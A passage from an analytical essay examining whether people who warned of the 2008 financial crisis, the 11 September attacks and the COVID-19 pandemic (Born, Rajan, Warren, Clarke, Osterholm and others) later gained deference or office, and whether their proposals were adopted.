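| Custom-made contracts | How should it define those that qualify for exemption? | Only those that businesses need to hedge particular risks | Left them legal without that limit |

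The table shows how far the policy moved between 1998 and 2010. The 1993 exemption did not extend to swaps that went through a clearing house, so in 1998 the agency was asking whether to allow clearing at all. Congress made it compulsory in 2010. Born accepted in 1998 that truly customised swaps between sophisticated firms might need less regulation. Many of AIG's contracts were of that kind, so a clearing requirement alone would probably not have stopped them, though reporting and capital rules might have.

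The law's similarity to her warning doesn't show that the warning caused it. Companies were already interested in clearing swaps in 1998, when the London Clearing House asked the CFTC for permission to do so. Government auditors had pointed out the market's systemic risks in 1994. In September 2008, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to regulate credit default swaps immediately.

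In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standardised over-the-counter derivatives should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. The European Union passed its own law in 2012, with clearing and reporting requirements much like the American ones, although Europe had no equivalent of the fight over Born's release. This rough comparison suggests that the United States would probably have adopted similar rules after 2008 even if she had never published it.

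She may have helped in other ways. Supporters of regulation could point to a federal document from 1998 when the industry said that nobody could have known, and her story gave journalists an easy way to explain a dull subject. But neither means that a proposal of hers was adopted, and the release did not make one.

The rules have lasted better than the enthusiasm for flood protection in New Orleans. Congress weakened one of them in December 2014 by repealing most of a requirement that banks move certain swaps out of the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits. Dumas, writing in July 2025, faults the CFTC for enforcing its powers unevenly and fears that deregulation is returning, but his examples are mostly newer products, such as contracts for betting on elections and sport, and how easily exchanges can introduce them. Better Markets would have had every reason to say so if the clearing or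 reporting requirements had been removed.

The requirements have probably survived partly because they are written into a statute and firms have built their businesses around them. Levees, by contrast, depend on money that politicians must find every year. Clearing houses also earn fees from the trades they handle, so some of the industry now has a reason to keep the rules. People who warn of disasters may therefore get more lasting results from a reform that creates its own supporters than from one that depends on the public remembering the disaster.

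### Rajan, White and Warren

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking risks that rarely went wrong but were disastrous when they did, such as selling credit default swaps. He warned that if losses came and banks did not know which of them was in trouble, they might stop lending to one another. That is close to what happened in 2007 and 2008. Summers, in the audience, called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided.

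Rajan became chief economic adviser to the Indian government in 2012 and governor of India's central bank in 2013. But he had held a senior post before the crash, and India had already asked him in 2007 to lead a committee on financial reform, so his reputation for foresight probably helped but wasn't necessary. He also got only part of what he had proposed on pay. He wanted managers to keep some of their earnings invested in the assets they managed until after they had left. Dodd-Frank required regulators to write rules on incentive pay at large financial firms, and they proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but did not finalize them.

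Rajan's later record as a forecaster is mixed, like most economists'. In December 2022 he said that India would be lucky to grow by 5% the following year, and the economy then grew by more than 8%. Forecasting growth requires different knowledge from analyzing bankers' incentives, so this error is weak evidence against his earlier argument. It would matter to someone who trusted him on every economic question.

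William White was the economic adviser of the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel-based bank for central banks. In 2003, at Jackson Hole, he and his colleague Claudio Borio argued that credit and asset prices could rise to dangerous levels while inflation stayed low, and that central banks should act against such booms. White retired in mid-2008. For most of the next decade he had access to governments, but no power over them, as chair of the committee that reviews member countries' economies at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

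Part of White's idea became policy. The 2010 international banking standards let regulators require banks to hold extra capital during a credit boom. Most central banks still did not raise interest rates solely to restrain a boom. In January 2016 White said that the world's position was worse than in 2007 and that central banks had essentially used up their ammunition. No comparable banking crisis followed in the next few years, and in 2020 central banks were still able to intervene on a large scale.

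Among those who gave warnings, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, has the clearest claim to having had her idea adopted. In the summer of 2007 she published an article proposing a federal agency to make financial products safer. She pointed out that nobody could legally sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of catching fire, while lenders could sell families a mortgage with the same chance of foreclosure. Mortgage defaults were already rising by then, so the article was partly a warning but mainly a proposal. This helped, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and few people doubt that the idea was hers.

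Warren was by then chairing the panel that oversaw the bank bailout for Congress. President Obama asked her to set up the new bureau, but he nominated someone else to run it because Senate Republicans opposed her. In 2012 she won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which let her vote on the matters she had warned about. In 2018 she argued that loosening the rules for medium-sized banks would make another crisis more likely, and Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that benefited, failed in 2023. People disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it. In 2022 she warned that the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises could cause a devastating recession, but no such recession followed.

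Her idea, once adopted, proved less secure than Born's. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, appointed by President Trump, told its staff to stop almost all work, and the administration tried to dismiss most of them. Opponents can disable a rule by disabling the agency that enforces it, and the bureau had more determined political enemies than the clearing houses do.

### Roubini and Whitney

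Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in September 2006 that the United States faced a housing bust and a deep recession. Many of his listeners were sceptical. By 2008 newspapers were calling him "Dr. Doom", and he became one of the most quoted economists in the world. He also spoke to legislators and at elite conferences. He has held no government post since the crash, though he had worked at the White House and the Treasury before it.

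Critics pointed out that he had been gloomy for years and that a recession was bound to prove him right eventually. His later forecasts partly support that complaint. In 2022 he predicted a long and ugly recession that might last through 2023, and said that US share prices could fall by 40%. The economy kept growing, and share prices rose by about a quarter in 2023. His reputation survived, which is consistent with Tetlock's account of what producers look for.

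Meredith Whitney's case is a clear example of deference to someone whose warning proved right. She was a little-known bank analyst when she wrote in October 2007 that Citigroup, then one of the world's largest banks, would have to cut its dividend or raise a great deal of capital. Citigroup's shares fell sharply, and it cut the dividend in January 2008. Her prediction was very good because it was about a specific bank and was confirmed within three months.

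In December 2010 Meredith Whitney said on *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local governments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that people should worry about it within the next twelve months. Investors were already nervous about municipal bonds, and they withdrew billions of dollars from funds that held them. Her fame from the financial crisis had plainly made people listen to her about local government debt. Defaults on anything like that scale did not happen, and her research firm and a hedge fund she started later both closed.

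The two forecasts relied on different skills. Whitney knew how to read a bank's accounts, and an observer could have traced her reasoning about Citigroup to them. A city's finances depend on taxes, state law and politics, and she had no comparable record in those areas. Being right about Citigroup justified more trust in her next opinion about a bank, but only a little more in her opinion about Chicago. Because her forecast about cities included a number and a date, everyone could see that it was wrong.

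### Bezemer's list of economists who foresaw the crisis

These people became well known partly because journalists chose them. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, tried a more systematic selection in a 2009 paper called "No One Saw This Coming". He searched for economists who met four conditions:

- They had explained how they reached their conclusion.
- They had gone beyond a fall in house prices to predict a recession, and had explained the connection.
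- They had made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They had attached some timing to it.

Bezemer found twelve people who passed his test: Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen, Jens Kjaer Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller. Born would fail because she gave no timing and did not predict a recession. Rajan and White aren't on the list either. Bezemer thought many of the twelve had succeeded because they tracked credit and debt as in a set of accounts, while standard forecasting models left finance out.

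Bezemer's conditions are good for identifying a real warning, but he looked for correct predictions and did not count the same people's false alarms. Richebächer, for example, had been writing about dangerous American credit growth for many years before 2007. Bezemer's list also does not show how many economists used accounting methods and expected no crisis, which we would need to know before crediting those methods with the predictions.

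The twelve also foresaw different crises. Harrison relied on a theory that land prices move in cycles of about eighteen years. Schiff, a stockbroker, correctly expected a housing collapse but also expected the dollar to collapse with it, and it rose in the panic of late 2008. Keen, an Australian, predicted that house prices in his own country would fall by about 40%. They rose instead, and he lost a public bet with another economist and had to walk more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to the top of Australia's highest mountain.

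Being on the list brought no consistent reward. Richebächer died in August 2007 and Godley in 2010. Schiff ran for the Senate in Connecticut in 2010 and lost the Republican primary. Keen left his post in 2013 after his university closed its economics programme, and then became a professor in London. Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, but for research on asset prices that he had begun around 1980, so the crisis may have made the prize more timely without being the reason for it.

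Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the twelve economists' citations, posts or media appearances before and after the crash with those of similar economists who gave no warning. Such a comparison would need care, because the crash increased interest in everyone who worked on financial instability. Hyman Minsky, an American economist who argued that long calm periods encourage reckless borrowing, died in 1996 but became far more famous after 2007 than he had been in his lifetime. The new attention went to his ideas and could not bring him access or office.

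## The attacks of 11 September 2001: commissions, Richard Clarke and the FBI agents

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people by flying three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and crashing a fourth in Pennsylvania. Many officials had expected al-Qaeda to attack something, whereas Brooksley Born had been almost alone among senior regulators in her 1998 warning. Afterwards, the members of two public commissions, the White House counterterrorism coordinator and several FBI agents got credit for foresight. Hardly anyone outside the government had seen the agents' warnings.

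### How many people expected an attack

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes widespread alarm among specialists. By 10 September, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence briefings had contained more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden. In late June, intelligence agencies issued an advisory warning of a high probability of "spectacular" attacks with many casualties. The US Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the embassy in Yemen closed, and about 20 countries joined operations against al-Qaeda cells. A senior official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center said he and a colleague had considered resigning to go public.

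When most specialists give the same warning, the fact that it came true is only weak evidence that any one of them is discerning. Suppose that one in five counterterrorism officials was discerning, and that 90% of the discerning ones and 70% of the others warned of a major attack in the summer of 2001. Knowing that an official gave the warning would raise the chance that the official is discerning from 20% to only 24%.

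But few of them expected the attack in the United States. Most threat reports pointed overseas, and they seldom specified a time, target or method. On 2 July the FBI told police forces that it had no information indicating a credible threat of a domestic attack, although it could not rule one out. On 10 September, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, FBI officials told congressional staff that the country's leading terrorist threat was two radical animal-rights and environmental groups. Someone who warned of an attack on American soil, or one involving aircraft, therefore stands out much more than someone who gave a general warning.

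People outside the specialist agencies were also less worried. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, questioned the threat reports that summer. The 9/11 Commission found that in 2000 and the first eight months of 2001, apparently no polling organisation thought terrorism was enough on the public's mind to include it in a major survey. Specialists generally knew about the threat, but it was still unusual to argue that it should come before other business.

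### The Hart-Rudman and Bremer commissions

Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, former senators from opposite parties, chaired the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, which the Defense Department set up in 1998 to review national security for the next 25 years. Its first report concluded in 1999 that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New World Coming*. Its last report, *Road Map for National Security*, published on 31 January 2001, called a direct attack on Americans at home "likely over the next quarter century".

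That warning was on record and specified a kind of event, a country, a period and a rough probability. But terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, so expecting another attack within 25 years took little insight. The commissioners also got the mechanism partly wrong, because they stressed the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the hijackers used knives and airliners. The warning was so broad that listeners could draw their own conclusions from it. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the first report, one member took it as support for missile defence.

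Hart and Rudman had plenty of access before the attacks, but little came of it. In spring 2001 they met the defense secretary, the secretary of state and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and got no commitments. Only two senators attended the hearing where Hart, Rudman and a fellow commissioner, Lee Hamilton, testified (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001). It was the third hearing those two had held on the subject in about a year, each on a different commission's findings. The press showed even less interest. The commission's executive director recalled "serious yawns" from the editorial boards of three leading newspapers in 1999, and USA Today covered the final report as a story about poor results in maths and science.

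After the attacks, reporters flooded the commissioners with calls, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Hart and Rudman then chaired a task force for the Council on Foreign Relations (2002), whose report opened by recalling their earlier warning. The task force said the next attack would in all likelihood cause even greater casualties. No later attack in the United States has caused nearly as many, but the government took many precautions, so it is hard to say whether this was a false alarm or a warning that people heeded.

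Hamilton became vice-chairman of the 9/11 Commission, which later endorsed one of the Hart-Rudman proposals. Like Born on the financial inquiry, he was helping to judge his own warnings. He had also led the House committees on foreign affairs and intelligence, which would have made him a natural choice anyway.

The commissioners' success earned them a little deference on other subjects. Carafano (2010), in *America Isn't Prepared for Another Big Disaster*, quoted the 1999 sentence about Americans dying on American soil and then the same report's forecast that some borders will "bend and some will break". He applied the forecast to violence on the border with Mexico, although the attacks had done nothing to confirm it.

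The other commission, the National Commission on Terrorism, had a narrower subject. Its chairman, L. Paul Bremer, was a former ambassador for counterterrorism who later gained high office. In June 2000 the ten-member panel reported that terrorists sought mass casualties in the United States and abroad. Its report, *Countering the Changing Threat of International Terrorism* (2000), called American policy "basically on the right track" but its implementation "seriously deficient". The panel wanted the military to take charge after an attack on American soil, and Tully (2000) reported concern that its remedies might violate civil liberties.

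Bremer made a sharper prediction in a speech in February 2001. He said the new administration was paying no attention to terrorism and would stagger along until a major incident, and only then organise itself. In May 2003 the same administration sent him to govern Iraq after the invasion. When newspapers revived the speech in 2004, he called his own criticism unfair.

Bremer got more power than anyone else discussed in this section, but his warning was probably not the main reason. He had been a diplomat for more than 20 years and was acceptable to the people making the appointment. Foreseeing a terrorist attack did not show that he could run a country. Many people blame his decision to disband the Iraqi army for strengthening the insurgency that followed.

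### From the proposed agency to the Department of Homeland Security

The Hart-Rudman commissioners had a finished proposal as well as a warning. They wanted to build a National Homeland Security Agency around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and move the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol into it from three different departments. In March 2001 Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to create the agency. Under Kingdon's theory, a finished proposal like this should do well when a policy window opens.

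Bush did not immediately adopt the Hart-Rudman proposal. In October 2001 he appointed Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to coordinate homeland security from an office in the White House. This was closer to the advice of a rival panel, the Gilmore Commission, which had recommended a national office for combating terrorism in the White House. The Hart-Rudman commission had rejected a coordinator on the White House security staff because it believed someone had to be accountable for carrying out policy as well as making it. A third group, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wanted a planning council inside FEMA. All three had warned of terrorism at home, so the attacks gave no reason to prefer one design to another.

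Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, introduced a bill that same month to create a department, but the White House opposed it for months. Ridge had to coordinate agencies whose budgets he did not control. In May 2002 the press reported that Bush had received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" five weeks before the attacks. On 6 June Bush proposed a department larger than the commissioners had asked for. Congress passed the law in November after a long dispute over the rights of the department's employees, and the department opened in January 2003 with Ridge as its head.

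| What the commissioners proposed in 2001 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| One agency, whose director has Cabinet status | Created a full department |
| FEMA as the core, with its regional offices strengthened | Moved FEMA in as one part among many, and it lost its direct line to the president |
| Coast Guard, Customs and Border Patrol moved in but kept distinct | Moved all three in, kept the Coast Guard whole and split Customs between two new bureaus |
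| Border Patrol separated from immigration services | Moved both in, under different bureaus |
| Scattered offices for protecting computer networks and infrastructure brought together | Moved in the main ones, including the FBI's warning centre |
| FBI and CIA left outside, with liaison officers at their counterterrorism centres | Left both outside |
| A Defense Department assistant secretary for homeland security | Created one, for "homeland defense" |
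| A single homeland security committee in each chamber of Congress | Named one in each, but other committees kept their powers |

The commissioners have a stronger claim to have shaped the law than Born has to have shaped the derivatives rules. Most of the law's main parts appear in a dated document, which a member of Congress had turned into a bill before the attacks. But the eight months of trying Ridge's office may have done as much to persuade the White House as the commission's foresight. The department also took in 22 agencies and offices with about 170,000 employees, while the commissioners had planned to merge four.

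The proposal in the last row required legislators to give up some of their own power. In 2011–2013 more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security, according to a task force report cited by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which urges Congress to consolidate them. Warners' proposals seem more likely to be adopted when they reorganise someone other than the people voting on them.

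The adoption of the proposal did not show that it was the right remedy. Rudman said that even if the government had adopted every recommendation at once, it probably would not have made a difference. One of the worst failures before the attacks was between the CIA and the FBI, and both the proposal and the law left those agencies outside the new structure. CIA officers had learned by March 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. According to the 9/11 Commission, FBI staff began looking for the two men only in late August 2001, and kept an experienced agent out of the search because they misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence. Bremer's panel had asked for better sharing between law enforcement and intelligence agencies, a recommendation that fits this failure more closely. Congress loosened the rules in the Patriot Act of October 2001,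 but many people outside the panel had wanted that too.

The merger may even have done harm. The commissioners chose FEMA as the core because it had been performing well, but it responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and many critics blamed this partly on its reduced standing inside the department.

### Richard Clarke's warnings in 2001

Richard Clarke had worked on terrorism at the White House since the 1990s and chaired the group of officials who met on urgent threats. In December 1999 he pressed for quick decisions on reports that al-Qaeda planned a series of attacks around the millennium. Jordanian police arrested one group, and US border inspectors caught Ahmed Ressam with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. No bombs went off, but the arrests confirmed that the danger was real. Such confirmation is rare when people act on a warning.

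His record in 2001, mostly in notes to Rice and her deputy, looks less precise when set out in full.

| Date | What Clarke wrote or said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | The government must decide whether al-Qaeda is a first-order threat; it has a presence in the United States | Cabinet-level officials first met on al-Qaeda on 4 September |
| 23 March | Terrorists might use a truck bomb outside the White House | No such attack |
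| 29 May | Attacks are likely, probably on Israeli targets and possibly on American ones | No such series of attacks |
| 28 June | A major attack, or several, is likely in July | July passed without one |
| 27 July | An attack has been put off for a few months but "will still happen" | Al-Qaeda attacked 46 days later |

A strict scorer would count several of these warnings as misses, though some of the plots may have failed because governments acted. The 9/11 Commission could not say whether the reports from the summer of 2001 concerned the September attacks. It also found that Clarke had based his view of al-Qaeda's presence in the United States on past cases rather than new reports, and that the hijackers were not the sleeper cells he had in mind. He was no more accurate than the CIA about the timing and place of the attacks.

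Clarke stood out more for pressing the government to decide. In January he asked Rice for an urgent meeting of Cabinet-level officials. He testified, according to American Rhetoric's transcript, that he was told his group should report to their deputies instead. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, cites the Commission's report as showing that the Cabinet-level group discussed Iraq and Sudan before al-Qaeda. A week before the attacks, Clarke asked Rice whether the government was serious about al-Qaeda, and told officials to imagine a day when hundreds of Americans lay dead.

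Clarke's persistence is good evidence that he judged priorities well, but it does not show that his plan would have worked. At the 2004 hearing, a commissioner asked him whether there was the remotest chance that adopting his January 2001 proposals at once would have prevented the attacks, and he said no.

### What Clarke gained, and his advice on Iraq

Clarke did not get a bigger job after the attacks. In October 2001 he became the president's adviser on computer security, a move he had asked for before the attacks, and a retired general took over counterterrorism. Clarke resigned early in 2003.

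Clarke became famous in March 2004, when he testified to the 9/11 Commission in the same week that he published *Against All Enemies*, a bestselling book accusing the Bush administration of neglecting al-Qaeda. He began his testimony by apologising to the victims' families for the government's failure and his own. The White House responded by letting reporters identify him as the anonymous official who had praised its counterterrorism work at a briefing in 2002. Clarke said he had stressed the good points, as presidents ask their staff to do. Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, suggested that he might have lied to Congress.

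Clarke's critics fairly pointed out that he had a stake in his story, because he was selling a book in an election year. A former aide and friend of his was also advising the Democratic candidate, John Kerry. Clarke replied under oath that he would not accept a post in a Kerry administration, giving up his most likely route to office to protect his credibility as a witness. But the main facts about his warnings did not depend on his word, because the Commission could read the memos.

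Iraq was the next large question on which officials might have trusted Clarke because he had been right about al-Qaeda. By his account, Bush asked him on 12 September 2001 to look for signs that Saddam Hussein was responsible for the attacks. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reported that Clarke's office sent Rice a memo on 18 September saying it had found no compelling case that Iraq had planned or carried them out. Documents released in the National Security Archive's *The Iraq War* (2010) show that by late November Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was discussing with the regional commander how to remove the Iraqi government. The invasion began in March 2003.

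The officials who dismissed Clarke's advice knew his record better than anyone, and the subject of the memo was close to his expertise, whereas Meredith Whitney's forecast about American cities was further from hers. This appears to be a case of a correct warning that earned no deference, but it is not clear-cut. The administration's main public argument for war was about weapons, on which Clarke had no special record, so it could accept his view of the attacks and still invade. He also made his public case that the war damaged the fight against al-Qaeda mostly in 2004, a year after the decision.

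George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, was as alarmed as Clarke in the summer of 2001, and told investigators that "the system was blinking red". He kept his job until 2004, and Bush relied on his agency's conclusion that Iraq had banned weapons, which inspectors never found. Both men had been right about al-Qaeda, and officials listened to the one whose advice on Iraq fitted their plans. Tenet's position as head of the CIA may explain some of the difference, but the result still resembles the experiments in which people thought better of sources who agreed with them.

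Clarke kept his standing outside the circle he had criticised. In 2013 President Obama put him on a five-member panel to review government surveillance, and Congress later ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, as the panel had recommended. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reported on a talk he gave in 2017 after co-writing a book on ignored warnings. He told the audience that seas could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, which is far more than the consensus estimate and is not supported by his record on al-Qaeda.

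### The Phoenix memo and the Minneapolis office

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters about the "possibility of a coordinated effort" by bin Laden to send students to American flight schools. He had noticed that many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He asked the FBI to list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information on applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks, and nobody acted on it.

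Williams's memo looked uncannily accurate after the attacks, but he told investigators he had been worried about someone planting explosives on an aircraft, as in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, not about suicide pilots. The memo was internal and came to light because it fitted the disaster, and nobody has counted the FBI's other memos raising concerns in those years. The 9/11 Commission did not think acting on it would have uncovered the plot, though doing so might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

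That case began on 15 August, when agents in Minneapolis opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 but could barely fly. They had him arrested for overstaying his visa. The case agent suspected a hijacking plan and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. Headquarters said there was too little evidence of the link to a foreign power that the law required for an intelligence warrant. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", a supervisor said that was exactly his intention, because he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center.

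This warning came closer than any other here to naming both the method and the target. The supervisor may have been trying to win an argument by choosing the most alarming example he could think of. But few officials that summer were imagining an airliner as a weapon, so this exchange deserves more weight than a general prediction that al-Qaeda would strike. Moussaoui had received money from one of the plot's organisers, although investigators never showed that he was meant to join the hijackers.

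The best-known person from the Minneapolis office is Coleen Rowley, its chief lawyer. In May 2002, eight months after the attacks, she wrote to the FBI's director, accusing headquarters of obstructing the investigation. Her letter was a complaint about how her superiors had treated other people's warnings, not a warning made before the attacks. She testified to the Senate on 6 June, the day that Bush proposed the new department, and *Time* made her one of its three Persons of the Year. Williams and the Minneapolis agents also gave evidence to Congress, but few people remember their names.

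Rowley's fame did not bring her deference or public office. In early 2003 she wrote to the director again, warning that invading Iraq would increase the risk of terrorism and that the FBI was not ready for it. The letter reached the newspapers but had no detectable effect. She retired at the end of 2004, and two years later ran for Congress in Minnesota as a Democrat and lost.

After the attacks, Congress made changes like those the agents had wanted. A law of November 2001 required flight schools to notify the government before training foreigners on large aircraft, which is close to what Williams had proposed. But the public did not learn of his memo until the following May, and the hijackers' flight lessons were reason enough for the law. In 2004 Congress let investigators obtain intelligence warrants against foreigners suspected of terrorism without linking them to a foreign power, a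 change some called the "Moussaoui fix". The Justice Department later said it had never used the power, which expired in 2020.

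## COVID-19: the people who had warned of a pandemic

In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan, China, began treating people for a pneumonia later traced to a new coronavirus. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Infectious disease specialists had expected a pandemic for decades. Most had given much the same warning, as the counterterrorism officials had in the summer of 2001, so a warning alone did little to distinguish one specialist from another.

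### How much the warnings specified

Four earlier warnings attracted much of the attention in 2020. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, published two essays in 2005 about the next flu pandemic. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of global health work, gave a TED talk in March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first report, *A World at Risk*, which stresses that the board works independently of its founders, the World Bank and WHO. A month later the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Gates's foundation and the World Economic Forum ran Event 201, an exercise in which participants responded to a fictional pandemic.

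| | What it described | Cause | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterholm, 2005 | A flu pandemic that was bound to come | Influenza, possibly the H5N1 bird flu strain | Unknown | Possibly hundreds of millions of deaths |
| Gates, March 2015 | Whatever kills more than 10 million people | "most likely to be a highly infectious virus rather than a war" | "in the next few decades" | Over 10 million deaths |
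| Monitoring Board, September 2019 | "a very real threat" of a pandemic | A fast-moving respiratory pathogen | None | 50 to 80 million deaths and nearly 5% of the world economy |
| Event 201, October 2019 | An invented pandemic | A coronavirus from pig farms in Brazil | None | 65 million deaths |

None of the four gave a probability. Osterholm (2005), in *En previsión de la próxima pandemia*, a Spanish version of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, was sure that a pandemic would come but admitted that scientists could not know when, or whether it would be as severe as the one in 1918. The historical rate alone, three flu pandemics in the previous 87 years, suggests about a 40% chance of another within 15 years. The next one, in 2009, began with a swine flu virus rather than the bird flu strain he had worried about, and it killed about as many people as ordinary flu does in a year. COVID-19 was caused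 by a coronavirus, not an influenza virus.

Gates's sentence, which appears in Rev's *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, is easier to check because it includes a threshold, a period and a comparison. COVID-19 passed the threshold within two years, and a virus caused it. But Gates said only what would probably cause such a disaster, not that one would happen. Fortune (2015) described the talk as a plea to prepare for a global flu epidemic. Gates (2015) made a firmer claim in a medical journal the same month, writing that the existing system, even if it worked perfectly, "would not contain a more infectious disease" than Ebola. This judgement about institutions proved right.

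The Monitoring Board named the right kind of disease three months before it appeared. But the figures from its report quoted in The Independent's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions* suited a deadlier pandemic than COVID-19, and the phrase "a very real threat" would fit almost any outcome. The Board had better evidence for its account of governments' neglect. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019), the Board reviewed earlier panels' recommendations after the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola epidemic, and found that governments and agencies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all.

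Event 201 resembled the real pandemic most closely, but its organisers had not offered it as a forecast. Viral stories presented its 65 million simulated deaths as a prediction about the new virus, as Snopes describes in *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* The organisers denied this on 24 January in *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, told Nautilus that its model was "relatively crude". *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) mentions an earlier exercise in which terrorists released smallpox in American shopping malls. An organisation that rehearses many kinds of outbreak will probably have rehearsed something like the next one, so the resemblance shows little foresight. It does show that specialists thought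 a coronavirus pandemic was plausible, which was reasonable after the SARS and MERS outbreaks.

The four statements were also less independent than they look. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security report assesses preparedness for high-impact respiratory pathogen* (2019), the Monitoring Board had commissioned the Center to assess preparedness for a respiratory pathogen. The Center then ran Event 201 with Gates's foundation. Because these groups paid for and read one another's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

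Some specialists were more specific about the timing or the cause. Healio's *‘We should have been prepared’* (2020) recalls that Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said in January 2017 that "we will definitely get surprised in the next few years". In 2018, the Johns Hopkins Center named RNA viruses, the group that includes coronaviruses, as the biggest pandemic threat. Fauci's prediction had a rough deadline and came true, though a prediction of a surprise from an infectious disease is easily fulfilled.

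### What Osterholm and other warners gained

Journalists and institutions went back to the old warnings as soon as the virus spread. In March, the World Economic Forum (2020) published an article about Gates's talk. In *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, published in May, Osterholm (2020) quoted the end of his 2005 essay, where he imagined a commission like the one on the 11 September attacks asking how well leaders had prepared when they had "clear warning".

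But Osterholm had been prominent long before COVID-19. According to Minnesota Monthly's *The Pandemic Prophecy*, a profile from the 2000s, he was already advising federal health officials and speaking to the media. The television presenter Ted Koppel called his article "required reading for all Americans", and both the sitting health secretary and his predecessor came to a conference he hosted. Some of the attention he got in 2020 was therefore a return to an earlier peak, and some came from demand for any epidemiologist who could speak clearly on television.

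In November 2020 President-elect Joe Biden named a coronavirus advisory board that included Osterholm, Luciana Borio and Rick Bright. Borio had worked on biodefence at the National Security Council and co-wrote a newspaper article in January 2020 urging the government to act before the virus caused an American epidemic. Bright had led the federal agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs until the Trump administration removed him in April. In May he told Congress that without better planning the country could face its "darkest winter in modern history", and American deaths peaked the following January.

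The board allows a rough comparison between people who had warned of a pandemic and other experts. Its three co-chairs were David Kessler, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general, and Marcella Nunez-Smith, a Yale researcher on health inequality. None was known mainly for predicting a pandemic, and all three took posts in the new administration's health effort. Osterholm, Borio and Bright did not, though they may not have wanted to. Ron Klain, who had also warned early, became Biden's chief of staff. He had coordinated the American response to Ebola and wrote in January 2020 that Trump was not ready for the coronavirus, but he had also worked for Biden on and off since the 1980s.

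Access to officials did not bring agreement either. Days after joining the board, Osterholm suggested in an interview that a national lockdown of four to six weeks, with the government replacing lost wages, could control the virus. Other advisers distanced themselves from the idea, and Biden said he would not shut down the economy. The board ended when Biden took office. In January 2022 Osterholm, Borio, Bright and other former members published three articles in a leading medical journal asking the administration to change its strategy, which suggests they had not been able to persuade officials in private.

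Osterholm's forecasts during the pandemic were uneven. In January 2021 he said a more contagious variant would cause a surge like a category 5 hurricane within 6 to 14 weeks. Michigan had a severe wave that spring, but the national wave was modest, partly because vaccination was moving quickly. He had been right about a danger he had studied for decades, but forecasting the size of a particular wave was much harder.

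Congress created independent commissions after the 2001 attacks and the financial crisis, and Hamilton and Born got some of their influence from them. It did not create one for COVID-19. House Republicans ran a select subcommittee, but members mostly used its hearings to attack or defend particular officials. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, found that nobody had yet fully audited how the government made its decisions, so Osterholm's question about the verdict has no official answer.

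### The fund, the White House office and the treaty

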